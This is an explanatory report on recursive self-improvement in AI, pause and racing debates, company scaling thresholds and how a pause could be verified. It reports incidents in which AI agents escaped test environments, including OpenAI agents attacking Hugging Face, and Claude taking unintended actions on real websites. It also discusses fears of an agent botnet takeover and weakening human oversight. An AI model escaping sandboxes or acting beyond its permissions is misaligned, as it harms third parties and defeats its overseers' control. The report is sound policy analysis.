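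The founders want to build an AI that poses its own research questions, answers them and learns from each round. Clune works on open-ended algorithms, which keep going after they solve a problem, where an ordinary program would stop. They look for a harder problem, run an experiment, check the result against their hypothesis and use what they learned to choose the next experiment. The company has said little about how it will build such an AI.

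Accounts of its funding differ. Dagens PS reported $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, but the headline of the report it linked to gave $500 million. A week later, Schlak put the total at more than $650 million, so the higher figure is better supported. The lower one may date from an earlier stage of the fundraising. Schlak gave no valuation, but in January Axios had relayed a Bloomberg report that the round could value the company at around $4 billion. If that was the value before the new money, adding $650 million gives $4.65 billion, so the Dagens PS valuation is plausible but unconfirmed.

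This is a very large amount for a company with no established product. But if Garfinkle's figure is roughly right, Anthropic spends as much on research compute in about two weeks. Recursive Superintelligence can't win by running more experiments than Anthropic, so it will need better ideas about which ones to run.

In July 2026, Clune estimated about a 10% chance of a self-improving AI within two years and 50% within five. So even a founder with reason to be optimistic thinks it unlikely by the summer of 2028. His forecast doesn't contradict OpenAI's goal for March 2028, because that goal is a supervised AI researcher, which is easier to achieve.

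Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI when he spoke to Schlak, is more doubtful. He thinks the main gap is in checking the results. An open-ended algorithm that can't tell whether its latest idea was good may stall after one round, however much money investors provide.

Ricursive Intelligence, which is easily confused with Recursive Superintelligence, uses AI to design chips. Improving AI this way is slower than rewriting training software, because a factory has to make each new design before anyone can train a model on it. But better chips would ease the shortage of compute that may limit improvement through software alone. Both start-ups are working on AI that improves AI in a broad sense, but only Recursive Superintelligence is trying to automate the research itself.

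### Warnings from companies that are selling shares

OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe that their models will become far more capable, and warning that a product is powerful also advertises the product. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June, three days before it published its essay, and OpenAI announced its own that month. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it was preparing to go public.

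AFP reported several versions of the complaint. Gary Marcus said the two companies' talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash against AI. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring about regulation that would sideline its competitors, and the French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objected that talk of future dangers distracts from present ones, such as job losses and surveillance.

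These critics agree that the companies are acting out of self-interest but disagree about what that interest is. Sacks's view implies that Anthropic wants strict rules, while Marcus's implies that it is making a gesture it doesn't expect to have to act on. Both could be partly true of a large company, but the same statement can't be good evidence for both.

Mikael Gullström made the argument most sharply in a September column for Dagens PS, which had relayed Olson's alarm in July. In *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* ("Doomsday is the AI industry's best sales argument"), Gullström (2026) wrote that it was no accident that Anthropic's researchers were warning of human extinction in the week the company was preparing the largest share offering in history. He called this a sales pitch and admitted that the media, himself included, fall for it every time.

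Gullström's main example is Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that everyone will be dead within ten years at over 10%. He thinks such predictions sell because they are precise, and compares them to analysts' price targets for shares. In August 2025 a Swedish outlet picked 44 shares with an average expected gain of 59%. A year later none had reached its target, and the group had fallen 6% while the market rose 16%.

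The comparison is a good reason to distrust confident numbers about the future, including Brown's multipliers that arrive "faster and faster". It works less well against Hubinger, who said "over" 10%, which is a rough lower limit. It also doesn't cast doubt on measurements of the past, and Anthropic's figures on merged code and research spending are more like measurements than forecasts.

The usual reply is that a motive does not make the data false. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) made this argument in May, in an article about the institute that published the essay a month later. Axios accepted that the institute helps Anthropic's brand as the responsible AI company, but concluded that this did not make the admission about recursive self-improvement "less real". Jack Clark told Axios that the aim had always been to "tell the whole story".

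The dates also weaken the idea that the companies invented the subject for their share sales. OpenAI announced its goals in October 2025, months before either company filed. And if warnings of catastrophe helped sell shares, Anthropic would have reason to put them at the front of its prospectus. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger, though Garfinkle found references to "existential risks to society" and Huxiu lists recursive self-improvement among the disclosed risks. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these passages are a poor guide to what Anthropic thinks will attract buyers.

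Brown's presentation supports the critics better. It was aimed at people deciding whether to buy shares, and it described self-improvement as a competitive advantage that would be "hard to replicate". The companies seem to have more commercial incentive to exaggerate how fast their models will improve than how dangerous they are. Readers who suspect that motive therefore have most reason to doubt the forecasts of speed, and Olson's claim about the next big step depends on those forecasts.

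The incentive also remains. OpenAI's own share sale is now likely next year, as Parekh (2026) wrote in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Yet Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September Pachocki described the growing dangers of faster AI progress and said he hoped the industry would slow down. It would be odd to tell this to investors who are paying for growth, unless they assume the industry won't slow down.

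Outside checks on the companies' claims are limited. The US securities regulator reviews a filing before a company can sell shares, but it doesn't vouch for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The law punishes companies that mislead investors, which makes the spending figures in a filing more trustworthy than those in a blog post, but it gives less protection against optimistic statements about future research. METR has checked Anthropic's claims about speed from inside the company, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

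Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had identified this weakness by January. They found that policymakers can't reliably see how far companies have automated their research and depend too much on what the companies volunteer, Axios reported. They recommended targeted reporting requirements but warned that badly designed ones could backfire. OpenAI now says the law should require developers, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

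## Whether stopping would only let less cautious developers get ahead

Under the heading "Måste det gå så fort?" ("Does it have to go so fast?"), Staunstrup reports Olson's doubts about the argument that if companies stopped, less cautious developers would get there first. This argument suits the companies that make it, but it could still be true.

Anthropic's June essay makes a strong version of the argument against pausing alone. In it, Favaro and Clark accept that any one company could pause immediately, but they expect a lone pause to achieve little because another company would take the lead and carry on. If that company took fewer precautions, the pause would have made the outcome worse.

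In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) says he thinks only a company with a lead and some market power has the money and time for safety measures, such as monitoring its training runs more closely or delaying a risky project. He thinks that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views.

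The argument against stopping works only if rivals are close behind and less careful. The leader must also stay careful while it races, and its lead must give it some influence over the others.

### How far behind the rivals are

The usual example of a less cautious rival is a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, meaning it publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached each major open-weight model's score on a benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

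The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The gap at release has no obvious trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95.

Other measurements mostly put the gap at four months or more. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for open-weight models in the first part of 2026. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. For hacking and other cyber skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a version of Epoch AI's index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests and found a gap of four to seven months, down from an earlier gap of six to ten.

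*How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public test, so the private figure is probably more accurate. These comparisons also leave out stronger models that American companies have not released. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, a three-month gap represents more progress than it used to.

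It is also easier for a rival to catch up with a leader that has stopped than to move ahead of it. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. One extraction method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If American companies paused, a rival that relied on distillation would soon run out of better answers to copy. The committee is not neutral, since it wants Congress to support American alternatives to Chinese models, but this finding weakens the case for racing. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported that China's lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

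Anthropic's nearest rivals are American, however. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects the company to end up with a lead of less than a month. If that is right, OpenAI or Google would overtake Anthropic within weeks if it paused alone, as Favaro and Clark say. But if all the leading American companies paused, public evidence suggests that Chinese developers would need two to ten months to catch up, and longer to get ahead if they depend on American models.

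### Whether those rivals are less careful

The evidence that open-weight models are less safe is fairly good. Users can remove their guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) pointed out, and a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Defenders of openness reply that everyone can use the models for protection too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in. But releasing a model without strong safeguards is a different kind of carelessness from letting AI build its successor unsupervised, and a company could do either without the other.

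The attackers in that break-in were OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from a test environment. This counts against the idea that the danger comes mainly from companies trailing the leaders. Anthropic may well be more careful than OpenAI, and CA23, who criticises Anthropic's strategy at length, grants that its models misbehave less in everyday use. But *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. In September he resigned and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

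OpenAI's leaders also say they are worried. In July more than 1,000 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter warning that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. Signing a letter is easy, and Thompson complains that most of the signers then went back to building more powerful AI. Still, if they mean what they signed, Anthropic's nearest rivals are the developers most likely to agree to a joint pause.

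### Whether the leader stays careful

A careful company's lead only matters if the company stays careful under pressure. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, points out in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that in 2026 Anthropic dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's promises to pause unsafe development. In September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The following month, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

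This list is one-sided. It leaves out contrary evidence, such as Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. It also doesn't establish that competition caused the changes. But a written promise to pause was the clearest commitment a company could make to stay careful when caution put it at a disadvantage, and Anthropic gave up that promise while competing with other developers.

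According to Parekh, Axios reported in November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Employees also debated whether to train new ones at all. It is a good sign that they are having this argument, but keeping a model inside the company does little to slow self-improvement, because the company can still use it to do research.

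### What a lead is good for

CA23 gives two reasons to think leading helps. Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and commercial success makes it easier to influence policy. Both are plausible, but a company can also use its influence to weaken regulation. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic withheld its support from a California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions. Leading also puts pressure on rivals to speed up, and gives them better models to copy.

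Success may even have made Anthropic less persuasive. Siegler (2026), in *What if Anthropic is Right?*, observed in August that opinion had turned sharply against the company, partly because people now saw it as the leader rather than an underdog. Many now assumed its warnings were self-serving.

A lead could also give cautious developers time to work on safety. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended this idea in a debate over whether people at AI companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a strategy he opposes and calls SURA. He would most like a mutual pause that includes governments. If that fails, he wants the companies most concerned about safety to pause among themselves. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he repeats this. As a last resort, he wants those companies to get as far ahead as they can, use the lead to make their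 AI safe, and release it just before a more reckless company catches up.

This last resort requires a long lead, but the argument against pausing depends on rivals being close behind. If they are a few weeks behind, a pause gives away first place, but the leader also has only a few weeks to use for safety work. If they are a year behind, the leader has plenty of time for safety work, but also less to fear from stopping for several months.

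Others object on moral grounds. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is in practice the same as the openly nationalist case for American dominance. Both rest on the assumption that "we are the good guys" and should therefore build the dangerous thing first. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, who would struggle to meet it with this much doubt about rivals and leads.

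### Two developers deciding whether to pause

A simple game helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do. If both pause, each gets 4, and if both continue, each gets 1. If only one continues, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The numbers are only illustrative.

Let p be the chance that the other developer pauses. Then:

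value of pausing = 4p

value of continuing = 3p + 1·(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Pausing is better when 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, or when p is greater than one half. Both developers do best if both pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other enough. Making cheating easier to spot could therefore change the outcome, even if neither developer's goals change.

Now suppose that a developer who continues alone gets 5 instead of 3. Continuing is then worth 1 + 4p, which is always more than 4p, so each developer continues whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1. Trust doesn't help here, because even a developer certain that the other would pause would get 5 by continuing and only 4 by pausing. A penalty would help. If breaking an agreement reduced the lone continuer's payoff by 2, back to 3, trust would matter again.

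Much of the dispute is about which of these games the companies are in. Someone who thinks uncontrolled self-improvement would probably end in disaster will put the payoff for getting there alone at 3 or less. Someone who expects the winner to control the technology and dominate the economy with it will put it at 5 or more. Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic would expect to pause if other leading developers verifiably did, which fits the first game. They also warn that the incentive to cheat would be "enormous", which sounds more like the second. Anthropic seems to see itself as willing to cooperate and to fear that its rivals are not.

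The game also makes each developer's choice permanent, while real companies can change course. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a pause in which one company stops its frontier training and capability research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and starts again if nobody follows. The company can define the pause to suit its own projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.

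With the same illustrative payoffs and ten rounds, a company gets 10 if it and its rival both always continue. If it pauses for the first round, it gets nothing in that round, then 36 over the other nine if the rival joins in, or 9 if the rival doesn't and the company resumes. Pausing is therefore worth trying if the chance that the rival joins is above about 4%. But if a company that paused alone for one round lost the race and got nothing afterwards, that chance would have to be above 28%. Irving's proposal therefore looks very good if a company can recover from a short pause, and much riskier if it can't.

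He also sees a practical problem with a conditional pause. The company has to decide whether its rivals are really following, based on ambiguous evidence and some guesswork about their strategy. Companies rarely act on evidence like that, so it might be easier to persuade one simply to stop.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race with any number of teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

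A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety.

They did this under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table shows the risk of disaster their formulas give when e = 1 and μ = 2. Setting μ to 2 means that teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

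| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in all three rows, but it makes the race slightly safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

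Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability is usually the most dangerous, though it can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With five teams that know no one's capability, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

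AI companies publish benchmark results, and OpenAI has published its pretraining loss, so they are probably closest to the bottom row. There, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader with a tiny lead takes almost no precautions. This supports Decker's claim that a lead allows for more safety, but it is worrying for a company that may be less than a month ahead.

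The model also gives a reason to doubt that the problem is a few reckless companies. All of its teams have the same attitude to risk, but they still cut corners because they fear losing to one another. By that logic, each company could honestly describe the others as less cautious.

But the model leaves out governments and the option to pause, allows only one winner, and can't represent a company that is careful by nature. The result about knowledge applies to knowing how capable the teams are, so it is not a reason to avoid checking whether they keep an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and making agreements to escape the equilibrium.

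### Oversight, access and competition

Some critics doubt that the leading companies should be treated as the careful ones. The journalist Kelsey Piper argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to reduce human oversight. As AI took over most of the work of developing better AI, people would depend on its reports to know what is happening. Piper thinks the public would try to stop this if it understood the plan, and she wants regulation.

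She describes this as the plan for "next spring", which looks too early because OpenAI's target is March 2028. Her description is otherwise close to what the companies say. OpenAI says people will still supervise its automated researcher. Favaro and Clark also expect people to keep supervising, but they concede that the tools this would need may be impossible to build. Piper's worry seems justified, because both companies are promising a kind of supervision that nobody has yet shown to work at that scale.

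Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI education group fast.ai, proposed on Twitter that the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else has access to it (quoted in June by Willison, 2026). Howard reasons that the frontier then can't advance, "by definition", and that no company becomes too powerful. He accuses Anthropic of doing the opposite, by using its best model for its own research while hindering others. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself and would rather open the technology up to everyone, but he argues that a company that calls for a slowdown should begin with itself.

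Howard's plan is a good test of sincerity, but it probably wouldn't stop the race. A company a month behind could use the best model to overtake its maker. It would then have to stop too, so the frontier would keep advancing as companies took turns leading. Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Howard directly, but its objection to pausing alone applies even more strongly to his plan, which would also give the least careful developers the best research tool available. His argument about power is stronger. If only the maker of the best model may use it to improve AI, that company could become very hard for anyone else to restrain.

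Cory Doctorow, a writer and technology critic, thinks the companies mainly fear each other. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), he points out that customers can switch chatbots very easily. As soon as one company releases a better model, its rivals lose business and have to spend billions to catch up. The companies would gladly agree to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids it, and if they did, they would lose customers to Chinese open-weight models. Doctorow argues that fear of superintelligence could persuade governments to allow such an agreement and protect the companies from Chinese competition.

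He and Anthropic both think that stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, and that a joint halt would need help from governments. Doctorow's account explains why executives might welcome a joint halt even if they didn't believe their own warnings. It doesn't explain why Coxon gave up his job, or why many researchers are anxious about models that their employers haven't released. The closest Anthropic comes to a reply is saying that it wants policymakers, civil society and other outsiders to help design any pause. That would guard against a cartel if those outsiders had the power to refuse terms that mostly protected the companies' profits.

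## Whether self-improving AI has an off switch

Even if every leading company wanted to stop, they would need a way to do it. Halting one system, one company's programme or all developers requires someone with the authority to decide, a warning that comes early enough, and something to shut off.

### Shutting down a running system

An AI model runs on chips that somebody owns or rents. The operator can end the program, cancel its access to other computers or cut the power, all without anyone's permission. Self-improvement is easier to interrupt this way than most other things agents do, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, often for months. A copy of the model on a few machines elsewhere might keep running, but it could not train a more capable successor on them.

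Someone has to notice the problem first, though, and when AI agents at several companies left their test environments in 2026, the companies did not always notice promptly. After the most serious case, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He offers no measurement to support this fear about future models, but it does show the limit of this kind of switch, since a company can cut the power to its own data centre but not to other people's computers.

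Problems inside the company may also become harder to see. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's work. With tens of thousands of agents working at once, someone who sees one behave oddly has to decide whether to stop that agent or all of them, and stopping all of them would halt much of the company's research.

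### What Anthropic's policy requires

A company can stop its own programme by telling its staff to stop training models and running experiments. The important question is whether anything would oblige it to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated AI research that the company can reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress could undergo a "dramatic acceleration" that is probably related to automation.

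The policy sets four conditions for that acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

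A doubling here means one year brings as much progress as two used to. Suppose compute normally grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would grow about 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

In July, Anthropic also excluded from its threshold the case where AI only offsets a decline in other sources of progress, keeping the overall pace steady. Progress would then be much faster than without AI, but a steady pace gives little reason to expect a runaway. The company says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". It revised the policy four times between April and July, and two of those revisions changed this threshold.

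Reaching the threshold does not automatically stop anything. Anthropic plans to respond by doing ambitious security research, testing Claude's behaviour systematically and improving its internal search for ways around its safeguards. It also wants to log all critical AI development in one place and have AI search the logs for threats from employees or the models. It will report on all this publicly, with a review by at least one outside expert.

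The policy recommends much more for the industry. At this level of capability, developers should be able to make a strong case that nobody could use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe, not even the company's own chief executive or a team backed by a leading state. They should also show that training has not given the models dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

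Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait, if necessary, until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic must then match their precautions before it continues.

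Both promises depend on facts about other companies, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to tell whether the promises apply. Neither promise requires Anthropic to wait in the situation Olson asked about, where a less cautious rival is close behind, because Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor careful competitors. In the policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

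That judgement belongs mainly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development can go ahead. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust is a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company.

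Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. People who bought shares in November therefore can't force or prevent a halt by voting. The trust is the closest thing to an independent body that could force a halt, because it could in principle replace directors who refused to stop. Outside reviewers can criticise the company publicly but can't stop it.

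### The warning to investors

An amended version of Anthropic's prospectus said the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, called this "a highly scary sentence" to put in such a document. Zinner reports that a second amendment soon followed, on 10 November, saying Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was still working out the implications.

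The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, so the determination means that, by its own definition, the company now expects this to begin. But the filing does not specify which future models will cross the threshold, how much acceleration they will bring or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold by mid-July.

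Anthropic may also have trouble recognising when to act. In the October prospectus, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in the November versions it added that this had already happened. Benchmark scores only become available after the research that produced the model is finished. If a company took six months to notice that progress had doubled in speed, it would have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate before making a decision. Including expected acceleration in the definition helps, but it makes the decision depend on forecasts that nobody outside the company can check.

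### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt to development at the higher of its two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI then requires strong security. A model reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that for several months. OpenAI must then stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

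OpenAI's commitment is firmer than Anthropic's, but it takes effect much later. The speed test would be met only after three months at five times the old pace, which amounts to fifteen months' worth of progress, although the test for a superhuman researcher could trigger the halt sooner. Competition can weaken OpenAI's commitment too, because the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

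The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resembles Anthropic's policy more closely. One level applies when AI has accelerated progress substantially beyond historical rates. Another applies when AI could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. The main response is tighter security, along with a risk review before the company uses such a model widely internally. All three companies wrote their own thresholds and decide for themselves when they have reached them.

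### Partial stops

The clearest recent case of a company slowing its own AI development came on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

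Its effect on self-improvement is probably small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) added the delay to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two or three days later in the model, though he thinks it slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues while the training run is delayed, so the run can use whatever the researchers and their agents have found by the time it starts.

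A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. This step gives up more, because it takes people away from research that would otherwise continue during the delay. Anthropic made a narrower change in October, when it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. That made testing safer but did not slow the development of new models.

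Another measure would pause the loop itself. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day waiting period during which it may not use a new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Lifland expects that to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He describes all these estimates as highly uncertain.

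Waiting periods would matter most if AI began improving itself rapidly. If every model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next one, a developer could complete at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year. With a 60-day wait, the limit would be six. Neither limit would slow a company much at the present pace of new models. But if AI could otherwise produce a better successor every week, a 60-day wait would cut the number of rounds from 52 a year to six.

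The rule has two obvious gaps. First, the company can keep using its older models for research during the wait, so work slows but doesn't stop. Second, Amodei would apply the rule only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Someone has to decide what is significant, and a company might release improvements in steps too small to count. Lifland's estimates for the longer period generously assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

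### The conditions for a joint pause

Anthropic's June essay is mostly about stopping together, because a company that stops alone may hand its lead to a rival. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

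A pause triggered by benchmark scores could come too late, while one triggered by forecasts would lead to arguments about the forecasts. If the agreement didn't say how the pause ends, companies might refuse to join for fear that it would be permanent. If each company judged its own compliance, the agreement would have the same weakness as the existing company policies.

The essay compares the problem with nuclear arms control and concludes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A silo is a fixed structure with one purpose, while the same data-centre chips can be used to train a frontier model one week and serve customers the next. Anthropic therefore thinks that even detecting a violation, a lower standard than verifying compliance, would be much harder than with other technologies.

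The essay's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It banned a class of land-based missiles, so once the two sides had destroyed their stocks, any such missile an inspector found was a violation. A pause on frontier training would leave millions of chips in legal use, and inspectors would have to find out what the chips were being used for. Anthropic adds that such verification systems took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long".

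Amodei has since become less favourable to a pause than his company was in June. In September, he wrote that "pacing" AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, though that trigger depends entirely on what one company believes.

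Lifland would reverse the order. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if those talks failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing to superintelligence regardless, and then he would go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Amodei and Lifland mainly disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. But Amodei also says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, a slowdown of a year or two by American companies alone would use up the whole lead.

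A US slowdown may also slow Chinese companies that rely on distillation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that these companies would have worse algorithms and models to steal. These effects make a domestic slowdown more worthwhile than the size of the US lead suggests, although how much China would slow down is uncertain. The paper suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later.

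### Verifying a pause

Verification could start with outside evaluators. The first step of Amodei's September plan is to give them roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how a company trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies and has since begun working with such evaluators.

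An evaluator inside a company could see whether its staff had stopped a training run, which nobody can tell from public benchmarks. But evaluators can only inspect places they know about, so they would be little help against a government that agreed to a pause and kept training in a secret facility.

Inspectors would need to keep track of chips to check how developers train their models. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes a design with three parts. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training, which inspectors can retrieve later. The developer keeps enough records of each training run to prove how it trained the model in the snapshot. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect enough of them for a secret run.

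Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run uses a share f of the chips, and inspectors check the records of n chips chosen at random, then:

chance of finding at least one involved = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

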